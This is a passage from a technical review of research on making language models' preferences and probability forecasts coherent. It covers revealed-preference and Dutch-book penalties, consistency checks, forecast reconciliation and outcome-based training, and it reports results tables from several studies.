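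Training moved the log-odds of each choice toward a multiple of the difference in utility. It also penalized position bias, changes caused by a third option, and preference cycles. An earlier version of the training used the utility target without these penalties, which helps separate their effects. In the table, strength is the change in log-odds for one extra percentage point of return, and fit is the share of variation in the model's preferences that a utility function of this form explains.

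| Training | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Strength | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.04 | 0.886 |
| β = 0.0001, utility only | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.355 | 0.73 | >0.999 |
| β = 0.0001, added penalties | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| β = 0.0045, utility only | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.587 | 0.66 | 0.998 |
| β = 0.0045, added penalties | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 | 0.72 | 0.994 |

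Both trained preferences were close to their targets, with estimated β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say the targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is about four of the reported standard errors from its estimate. The differences are still too small to matter much in practice.

Training on utility alone worsened the raw independence score, but this is misleading because training also made the preferences almost 20 times stronger, and stronger preferences lead to larger changes in the odds. Before training, adding a third portfolio typically shifted the odds between the other two by as much as 4 percentage points of return would. After utility-only training, the shift was worth about 1.3 points in the risk-averse model and 2.1 in the other. With the added penalties, it was worth about 0.6 and 0.1, respectively. These conversions are rough because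 they start from average scores, but they suggest that training on two-option choices helped somewhat with three-option choices, and that directly penalizing violations of independence helped more.

The penalty on cycles worked less well. With the added penalties, the risk-averse model produced cycles in five of 120 triples, while the utility-only version produced almost none.

All of these tests used sets of portfolios left out of training, so the excellent fit is good evidence that the model had learned one ranking of portfolios. But the test portfolios lay well within the range of returns and risks used in training. The targets for thousands of training examples also came from the same formula, so the model did not have to work out a ranking from a few preferences.

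The wording of the prompt also stayed the same, which may matter a lot. Before training, one rewording lowered Llama's estimated β from 0.0091 to 0.0002, and another lowered it to 0.0058. Buchanan and Foster tried these rewordings only on untrained models, so the new preference may not hold when the prompt is reworded.

### A penalty for inconsistent budget choices

Buchanan and Foster had to decide which utility function the model should follow. Andrews proposes a penalty that requires the model to follow some utility function but doesn't specify which one. The model receives a budget and a list of prices and decides how much of each good to buy. Each choice implies that the model ranks the chosen bundle at least as high as every other bundle it could have afforded.

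Suppose a model has $10 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves of bread cost $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, and it buys 5 apples. The model could have bought Tuesday's bundle on Monday for $5, so its Monday choice implies that it preferred Monday's bundle. But it could have bought Monday's bundle on Tuesday for $8, so its Tuesday choice implies the opposite. No utility function that values extra food can explain both choices.

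The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids such loops of any length. If a chain of choices ranks bundle X at least as high as bundle Y, then X must not have cost less than the budget when the model chose Y.

Afriat's theorem says that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. It is easy to see that a violation rules out a utility function. The harder part of the theorem is that one always exists when there is no violation. It can be found by giving each choice t a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ (roughly, the value of an extra dollar) such that, for every other choice s,

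uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t)

In the example, this requires u(Tuesday) − u(Monday) ≤ −5λ(Monday) and u(Monday) − u(Tuesday) ≤ −2λ(Tuesday). Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

Andrews measures how badly choices violate GARP with the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). Another bundle counts as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of the budget, and the CCEI is the largest e that removes all violations. On Tuesday, Monday's bundle cost 80% of the budget. If e is just below 0.8, that comparison no longer counts and the loop disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8, and the penalty, 1 − CCEI, is 0.2.

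The CCEI can miss a violation when a bundle costs exactly as much as the budget. If Monday's bundle had cost $10 on Tuesday, the choices would still violate GARP, but any e below 1 would remove the loop, so the CCEI would be 1 and the penalty zero. Andrews shows that such ties are extremely unlikely if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

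The penalty may also have little to correct on simple problems. Andrews cites a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 had an average CCEI above 0.997 in every domain, although that test used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Like the alphabetical judge, a model that spends every budget on bread would incur no penalty.

Andrews does not report training a model with this penalty. To test for transfer, one could train a model with the penalty on some budgets, then check whether its choices on those budgets and on new ones satisfy GARP together. Checking the new choices alone would not be enough, because they could be consistent with each other but follow a different utility function from the choices on the training budgets.

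Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, raise further concerns about the penalty. It might disrupt training in unexpected ways, developers have to choose its weight, and the CCEI can depend heavily on the test's design. They instead fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model, on the choices of simulated consumers who satisfy GARP. They tested it on data from an experiment with 154 real people, using each person's first 35 choices to predict later ones. Fine-tuning reduced the error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices.

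Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so coherent training data helped the model predict people who were not fully coherent. But the baseline was Chronos-2 before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from training on any data about prices and budgets. Training another copy on simulated consumers who violate GARP would show how much of the gain depends on coherence.

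## Penalizing probabilities that allow a guaranteed betting profit

Andrews's penalty on budget choices has a counterpart for probabilities, based on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. He treated stated probabilities as prices. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.7, a bettor may buy a ticket from the model for 70 cents that pays a dollar if it rains, or sell the model the same ticket at that price. De Finetti proved that the prices for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against them, meaning no set of bets at those prices that guarantees the bettor a profit.

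If the prices come from a probability distribution, each ticket's price is its average payout under that distribution. Every combination of bets then breaks even on average, so none can win in every outcome. The converse is more useful for training. If no combination of bets wins in every outcome, some probability distribution could have produced all the prices, so no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

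### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews turns the theorem into a penalty by computing how much a bettor could be certain to win. Let pᵢ be the probability the model states for event i, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on that event (negative if the bettor sells). Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is

L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

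The bettor chooses the bets that maximize the worst-case profit. The total stake is limited because otherwise the bettor could double any profit by doubling the bets. Finding these bets is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The maximum worst-case profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

If a forecaster gives 70% to rain and 60% to no rain, a bettor can sell the forecaster half of a $1 ticket on each outcome. The bettor collects 35 + 30 = 65 cents and pays out 50 cents whether or not it rains. The penalty is the guaranteed profit of 15 cents, or 0.15.

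*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that the penalty equals the distance from the stated forecast to the nearest coherent one, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the rain example, the nearest coherent forecast is 55% and 45%, which changes each probability by 0.15. Under the nearest coherent forecast, the bettor's expected gain per unit staked is at most this distance, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than the expected gain. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that the bettor can always guarantee a profit per unit staked equal to the distance.

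The worked example uses forecasts of a stock's next-day return, in units of its recent standard deviation. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel in every outcome, which leaves a guaranteed profit of about 0.011. The nearest coherent forecast raises the first two probabilities and lowers the third, each by that amount.

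A training step on this penalty would push the probabilities in the same directions, up where the bettor buys and down where the bettor sells. It would push all three equally, because the penalty contains no information about which number was wrong. Unlike the semantic loss, the penalty is zero for every coherent pair, including 0.7 and 0.3, so it doesn't favor certainty.

### Checking relations one at a time

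*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten separate checks instead of one program for the whole set. The negation check requires P(A) and P(not-A) to sum to 1. The conjunction check requires P(A and B) to be no higher than either P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1. The conditional check requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

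Forecasts can pass such checks and still be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three bills a 50% chance of passing and gives each pair of bills no chance of both passing. The forecasts for any two bills are consistent, since exactly one of them might pass. The forecasts for all three are inconsistent, because the chances of events that never coincide can't sum to more than 100%, and these sum to 150%. The linear program detects this contradiction and gives a penalty of 0.083 for the six probabilities. The full program covers every possible outcome, and each new event can double the number of outcomes, so it is practical only for modest sets of questions.

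The two approaches also weight errors differently. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market whose rewards follow the logarithm of the probability, so their measure penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. For example, the pair 0.5 and 0.6 and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 each have a sum that is 0.10 away from one. Andrews's penalty is 0.05 for both pairs, while Paleka and colleagues' measure is about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. Their measure seems better for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a lot.

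Some checks predict accuracy better than others. Paleka and colleagues compared violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Across forecasters, violations of the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

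### Correcting forecasts without training

Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's answers at inference time and leaves the model unchanged. It works in three steps:

1. Given a question, generate the related questions that a check needs, such as the negation.
2. Ask the model for a probability on each question separately.
3. Find the coherent probabilities that a bettor would use to exploit the answers, and return the one for the original question.

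This correction does not guarantee coherence even on the check it uses. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Combining 0.5 and 0.6 corrects the first answer to about 0.55, and combining 0.6 and 0.7 corrects the second to about 0.65, so a gap of about 0.1 remains. Repeating the correction shrinks such gaps, but the cost rises steeply. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few checks.

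The table shows the average violations of GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model, before correction and after four rounds of correction with one check. The expected-evidence check requires P(A) to equal the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B), weighted by P(B) and P(not-B).

| Measured on | No correction | Corrected for negation | Corrected for paraphrase | Corrected for expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
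| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Conjunction | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Conditional probability | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation removed almost 90% of the negation violations, but it doubled violations of the conditional check, raised those of the conjunction check almost sixfold and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the corrections don't reliably help with other checks or with accuracy. This is fair overall but understates the benefit of the expected-evidence correction, which reduced average violations on all ten checks and improved the Brier score. Some of this gain may come from combining several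 answers, since the paraphrase correction improved accuracy almost as much.

Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one (by squared distance) always lowers the total squared error over all the related questions, whatever happens, but it can raise the error on one of them. Suppose the forecaster with 70% for rain and 60% for no rain moves to 55% and 45%, and then it rains. The total error falls from 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 to about 0.41, but the error on the original question rises from 0.09 to 0.20, because the correction averages the 70% with the less accurate 40% implied by the forecast for no rain.

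Negated questions seem to get worse answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on outcomes reduced betting violations by 15% overall but increased negation violations by 46%.

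### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied the full linear program to forecasts of stock returns. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked about each event in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

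The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, across 15 models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Under the distance interpretation, making Mistral's forecasts coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average. Even gpt-oss-120b's small profits were too large to be rounding errors. Its incoherence wasn't mainly random, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, and averaging the repetitions reduced it only a little.

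More coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, presumably because daily stock returns are hard to predict. A small part of the correlation is mathematically guaranteed because incoherence always adds error. A profit of 0.199 on 14 events adds at least 0.003 to the Brier score. The rest of the correlation could reflect general ability. Improving either coherence or accuracy does not necessarily improve the other, as ArbitrageForecaster's negation results show. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) likewise found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that common ways of improving calibration (the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right) left logical violations unchanged.

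Incoherence grew when questions linked two stocks or two days. Adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, because the bettor can ignore them, so Andrews and Sarkar controlled for this by comparing sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were related. In a linked set for two stocks, four joint questions split one event into its parts, such as stock A falling sharply while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. In a dispersed set, the four joint questions covered parts of different events. Linking the questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days, which is about as large as gpt-oss-120b's entire profit on the basic questions.

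Irrelevant remarks had a much bigger effect, increasing the model's incoherence up to tenfold. The largest increases came from a user's gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" and from a statement of optimism. Mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a morning coffee also made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Each remark was the same for all 14 questions, so the model could have changed its view of the stock in response and still given coherent forecasts. The incoherence may arise because a number like 70% raises the probabilities of both an event and its complement, which then sum to more than one.

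Giving the model relevant information didn't reliably reduce incoherence. Listing how many of the 60 returns fell in each range reduced it, but telling the model to count them itself and start from those proportions increased it a lot, perhaps because the model counted differently in different sessions. Adding a news headline about the company also increased incoherence.

### All 14 questions at once

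When Andrews and Sarkar asked gpt-oss-120b about all 14 events in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level expected from rounding. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced the profit, but pairing less closely related events increased it.

This shows that the model can apply the rules. It is weak evidence that the model has coherent beliefs, because it can now choose four numbers for the four ranges and add them up to answer the rest. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) makes the same point about candidate answers shown together, which a model can make coherent "via simple arithmetic". If the separate answers had come from stable beliefs about the four ranges, they would have been coherent too.

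One could reply that the joint prompt reveals the model's real beliefs and that the separate questions elicit them badly. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one session with the remark about the phone battery, and in another without it, could help test this. A model with one set of beliefs about the stock should give the same probabilities both times, while a model that only reconciles numbers could give two sets that are each coherent but disagree with each other.

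Andrews and Sarkar suggest that training might encourage a model to reason through related events even when a user asks about only one. For such training, the penalty should use answers from separate sessions. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by doing arithmetic on the probabilities in the prompt, and learn nothing about answering a question asked alone.

### Where the penalty is blind

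A score of zero shows coherence only for the events in the set. A model could be coherent about the next day's return but contradict itself about the next two days. It could also contradict itself when someone rewords a question, unless the set includes both wordings.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that ordinary training makes this second failure likely. Suppose authors are evenly split on a claim, but those who assert it write 75% of the texts in a formal style and 25% of those in a casual style. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 75% in a formal context and 25% in a casual one. Each answer is coherent by itself, but a bettor can buy a $1 bet on the claim for 25 cents in the casual context, sell it for 75 cents in the formal one, and gain 50 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind won't change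 this. Style is evidence about what an author will write, but Dragonevskiy argues that the style of a user's question is no evidence about whether the claim is true, and that the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

Measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, an older open-weight model, fit this argument. The median guaranteed profit from betting against it was close to zero within one question format. More than 13% of statements allowed a guaranteed profit above 0.25 between a yes/no format in Russian and a true/false format in English.

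The penalty also doesn't measure accuracy, as with the alphabetical judge. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a dogmatic forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and incurs no penalty. Paleka and colleagues describe the opposite case, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything and so passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. Training on the penalty alone could produce either kind of forecaster.

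### First attempts at training

Andrews proposes the penalty for training, as do Andrews and Sarkar, but neither work reports a training run. Nobody appears to have trained a language model on the full linear program. Dragonevskiy has trained several small models on a restricted version, in which the bettor may combine only two answers at a time. One type of bet pairs a statement with its negation and earns |p + q − 1|/2, the same profit as under the full program for those two events. The other pairs the same statement in the Russian and English formats and earns half the difference between the two probabilities.

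The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts with known answers and penalized it for the bettor's profit. Profits on negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found both failures just described. Some answers were stuck at 50%, while others were extreme and consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth.

The second experiment added an anchor, a Brier score on statements whose truth was known. This table shows averages over ten runs for each kind of training, with profits measured on new statements.

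| Training | Profit on negation | Profit between formats | Profit on transitivity (not trained) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.0036 | 55.3% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 0.0200 | 83.2% |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 | – | – |
| Facts, anchor and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 0.0015 | 84.8% |

With the anchor, eight of the ten runs were stable by Dragonevskiy's criteria, and the penalty did not reduce accuracy. Some of the improvement on negation came from the anchor, since it gives the model the right answer to both the statement and its negation. The improvement between formats came entirely from the penalty.

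The penalty's benefit transferred somewhat to transitivity, here the rule that someone confident that A is larger than B and that B is larger than C must be fairly confident that A is larger than C. Training on facts alone made violations of this rule worse, while adding the penalty brought them below the untrained model's level. That level was already close to zero, so there was little room for improvement. Conjunctions had more room, with a guaranteed profit of 0.070 before training, but in the first experiment the profit was still 0.069 after training with the penalty.

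The penalty's benefit mostly carried over to new wording. Dragonevskiy repeated the training with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, then replaced the trained Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with one for "it is false that". The median profit was 0.005 with the penalty and 0.126 without it. With the penalty, it had been practically zero on the trained phrase, so the benefit depended slightly on the wording. This is far better than the result for the LoCo-LM trained only on negation, which failed completely with some new answer words, though Dragonevskiy changed the wording of the negation and not the answer words.

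Results for larger models are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B gave answers close to 0 or 1 on almost everything even before training, so the low betting profits against it partly reflect excessive confidence. One of its four training runs collapsed, but four further runs with two other settings of the penalty and anchor weights did not.

The bettor can also be a trained model. Dragonevskiy gave a small network a mix of Dutch books and decoys that could not guarantee a profit, without labeling them. The network learned to put 75% of its stake on the Dutch books, and the language model trained against it became about as coherent as before. A learned bettor might eventually search ordinary text for contradictions that nobody has listed, but so far it has only chosen among prepared bets.

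### Training toward one distribution

Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, train a model toward coherent targets instead of penalizing violations of coherence. They work with vision decision models, which take an image and return a probability for each answer option. When asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, one model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98, but gave only 0.31 to an option that merged "upper left" and "bottom right". Across the test set, merged options received 11.5 points less than the sum of the separate options' probabilities.

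Their method, CORE, starts with one distribution over the original options, a mix of the model's own answer and the correct label. It then regroups the options, adds up the probabilities in each group and trains the model to give those sums. All the targets for a question therefore come from that one distribution. The model sees only one version of the question at a time, so it can't use arithmetic to make its answers consistent.

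Noh and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move to make the grouped answers match the original ones. For the smallest model, CORE reduced this from 14.8 to 5.8 points, and the improvement held for wordings of "or" that were absent from training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct labels made the model more accurate but raised the figure to 19.3 points. CORE's results are good evidence of transfer to new questions and wordings. They are weaker evidence of transfer to new logical relations, because the tests used the same kinds of regrouping as the training.

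### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

Yuan and colleagues train a model that does see the related questions. From a forecasting question, their system generates its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecasts each question separately and explains its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the forecasts and explanations and revises the probability for each question.

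Its training loss gives about equal weight to the Brier score, staying close to the original forecasts, and a penalty for breaking the three kinds of rule. The penalty adds up separate violations instead of using the linear program. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts on 1,587 new questions. The middle violations column covers negations and sets of alternatives.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations in chains |
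|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without seeing related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Trained without the forecaster's explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest coherent forecast, no training | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The penalty made the forecasts much more coherent. It did not improve their accuracy or significantly reduce it. Yuan and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain they found to using the forecaster's reasoning to reconcile related forecasts. Removing the explanations eliminated most of the gain, which supports the claim that the reasoning matters. But a version that saw ten forecasts of the same question, and no related questions, kept nearly all of the gain, so their results don't support the claim that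 reconciling related forecasts matters.

GPT-5.1's result in the last row is also relevant to the 14 stock questions. When given the forecasts and the rules, GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction without any training, but its forecasts became less accurate.

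## What training does to the coherence of forecasts

Yuan and colleagues' penalty made forecasts more coherent but no more accurate. Developers can also reward accurate forecasts and check whether coherence improves.

### Why rewarding accuracy could produce coherence

A forecaster who gives 60% to both rain and no rain gets a total Brier score of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving 50% to both lowers the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and lower scores are better. Moving any incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set also lowers the total score, whatever happens.

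Geometry shows why an incoherent forecast gets a worse Brier score than the nearest coherent one. If we plot the forecast for rain on one axis and the forecast for no rain on the other, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either outcome is 0.02, the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5), plus 0.50, the squared distance from there to the outcome. Forecasting (0.5, 0.5) instead would therefore lower the score by 0.02 whether or not it rains.

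The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p. A model that minimized this expected score on every question would state the correct probability for each, given its information. Those probabilities would be coherent because they would all come from one distribution.

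*Everything Is Prediction* points out that the standard loss for predicting the next word in pretraining is already a proper scoring rule. But that loss scores predictions of text, and Dragonevskiy's example of formal and casual writing shows that a model can predict text perfectly without having consistent beliefs about what is true.

Even when training scores forecasts of events, the pressure toward coherence is weak. If the probabilities a model gives to an event and its negation have a sum that differs from one by d, correcting both equally lowers their combined Brier score by d²/2. A gap of 0.1 therefore adds only 0.005, while the score of a single 60% forecast is 0.16 or 0.36 depending on whether the event happens.

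Training also directly affects only forecasts on questions that resemble the training data. Suppose a model gives 60% to a type of event and 40% to its negation, and such events happen 30% of the time. If the training set contains the events but not their negations, training lowers the forecast for the event to 30% and doesn't directly change the forecast for its negation. The model is now more accurate, but its two forecasts sum to 70% instead of 100%. Without training on negations, the second forecast will rise to 70% only if the model derives both answers from one belief.

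### Training on outcomes and testing ten rules

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a forecaster on outcomes and then tested its coherence. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. Other language models wrote about 52,000 training questions from news articles, each with a short answer such as the name of a country's next prime minister. The researchers added 2,000 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

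On the open-ended questions, the model named an answer and gave a probability q that it was right. It earned 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance is p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. Every right answer also earned a bonus of 1. Without the bonus, the model answered "Unknown" and gave a probability near zero about 40% of the time, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.01 on average. With the bonus, it did so about 4% of the time. Rewarding only right answers was worse for calibration, and the model scored lower than it would have by always stating 0%.

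The reward did not compare answers to related questions. Chandak and colleagues tested the model on Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, using yes/no questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average violation of each rule, measured by the profit a bettor could make from it.

| Rule | What it requires | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
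| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| And | P(A and B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Or | P(A or B) fits within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
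| Chained conditional | The same for three events | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B) | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten | | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Violations fell on nine of the ten rules, and excluding negation, their total would have fallen by 25%. A second, statistical measure of the same violations fell by only 4% and improved on seven rules. The paper's main text gives larger improvements, 44% and 19%, but they don't match its table. The improvement is transfer to logical patterns left out of training, though it comes from one model and the differences have no error bars.

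Part of the improvement may have come from training the model to give lower probabilities. Suppose training had halved every probability. Two paraphrases at 80% and 60% would become 40% and 30%, so the gap between them would shrink. Halving also wouldn't break the rules for consequence, "and", "or", "and/or" and "but". It would badly break the rule for negation, because a coherent 70% and 30% would become 35% and 15%, which don't add up to 100%. In the results, total violations of the six rules that halving doesn't break fell by 35%, while total violations of the other four rose by 4%.

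Training could well have lowered the model's probabilities, because most guesses on open-ended questions are wrong. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B answered 19% of these questions correctly before training and 22% afterwards. Lower probabilities are unlikely to explain all of the improvement in coherence, since the model also improved on the conditional rule and the expected-evidence rule. Comparing the average forecast before and after training would help show how much of the improvement they explain.

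Another experiment by Chandak and colleagues shows that training on one question format can do little for forecasts in another. They trained one copy of the model on 20,000 open-ended questions and another on 20,000 yes/no questions. On new open-ended questions, the average score rose from −0.009 to 0.086 for the first copy but only to 0.004 for the second. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. The ten rules use yes/no questions, which made up less than 4% of the final training set.

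*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes training forecasters at a much larger scale and suggests adding rewards for consistency. These rewards don't depend on outcomes, so they could cover the negation of every training question and events whose outcomes won't be known until 2028.

### Better calibration without better coherence

Chandak and colleagues' training also improved calibration, including on general knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting. But calibration and coherence are separate, as Andrews notes, so a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still incoherent.

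Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster always says 50% when asked whether it will rain. When asked whether it will stay dry, the same forecaster checks the radar and says 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, and it does stay dry on 90% and 10% of those days, respectively. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but on any given day the two forecasts sum to 140% or 60%. Using the radar for both questions would improve the average Brier score on the rain question from 0.25 to 0.09, but it would not improve calibration.

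Matta and colleagues looked for such incoherence in language models' confidence in their own answers. They used two-step questions, such as who is the mayor of the town where a certain painter was born, and easier versions that name the town and ask only for its mayor. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the easier one, so confidence should be at least as high on the easier one. They measured confidence by having the model answer each question 16 times and taking the share of answers that agreed.

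Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, was less confident on the easier version of a question than on the harder one 31% of the time. Five other models, tested on much smaller samples, had rates from 14% to 40%. When the Qwen model stated its confidence in words instead, the rate was 4.9%, but this was because it claimed to be nearly certain of almost everything.

The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Two samples of 16 answers differ by chance, and a model with a true agreement rate of 70% on both versions would appear to break the rule about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops were large, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. The easier version also contains new information, which is a bigger problem. A model might wrongly place the painter's birth in Paris and be able to name the mayor of Paris. When the easier version gives the birthplace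 as a small village, the model should lose confidence, because it can't name the village's mayor. A coherent forecaster could make the same factual error and the same update.

Matta and colleagues' individual results are more mixed than their conclusion that better calibration leaves logical violations unchanged:

- Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22%. It also cut violations of the rule for combining the two steps by 41%, but barely changed how much confidence varied between paraphrases.
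- A version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on human feedback had 11% less calibration error than the original and 15% larger violations of the combination rule. It had also lost the ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.
- Sampling 16 answers instead of 4 reduced calibration error by 22% and increased the measured differences between paraphrases by 16%.

These findings are compatible with Chandak and colleagues' results. Only the human-feedback comparison involved training, and that training did not score stated probabilities against outcomes. Chandak and colleagues' reward did score them this way, so it could correct errors on particular questions, which tends to make related forecasts more consistent. A model can reduce its calibration error more easily, for instance by lowering its confidence on every question. Even with a reward for accurate probabilities,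 the gain in coherence was modest and did not extend to negation.

### Beliefs that drift when a model repeats itself

A model's answers to a single question can also be incoherent over time. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one long output, and tracked the probability of each option as the list of answers grew.

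The requirement they test is the martingale property, which says that the expected later belief equals the present one. Let θₙ be the model's probabilities for its next answer after it has given n answers, A₁ to Aₙ. Then for any number of further answers k,

E[θₙ₊ₖ | A₁, …, Aₙ] = θₙ

The expected-evidence rule, applied to a model's own answers, requires that giving an answer not change the model's probabilities on average. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 60% and writes B with that probability. Its probability for B might rise to 70% if it writes B and fall to 45% if it writes something else. The average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, so the rule holds. If the two later values were 80% and 50%, the average would be 68%. The model would become more confident in B on average after answering, even though its own answer was the only new information.

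Kim and colleagues found that the beliefs of Llama-3.1-8B, an older open-weight model, drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. They drifted less when the prompt included a few "seed" answers, which the researchers collected by asking the question separately in the ordinary way.

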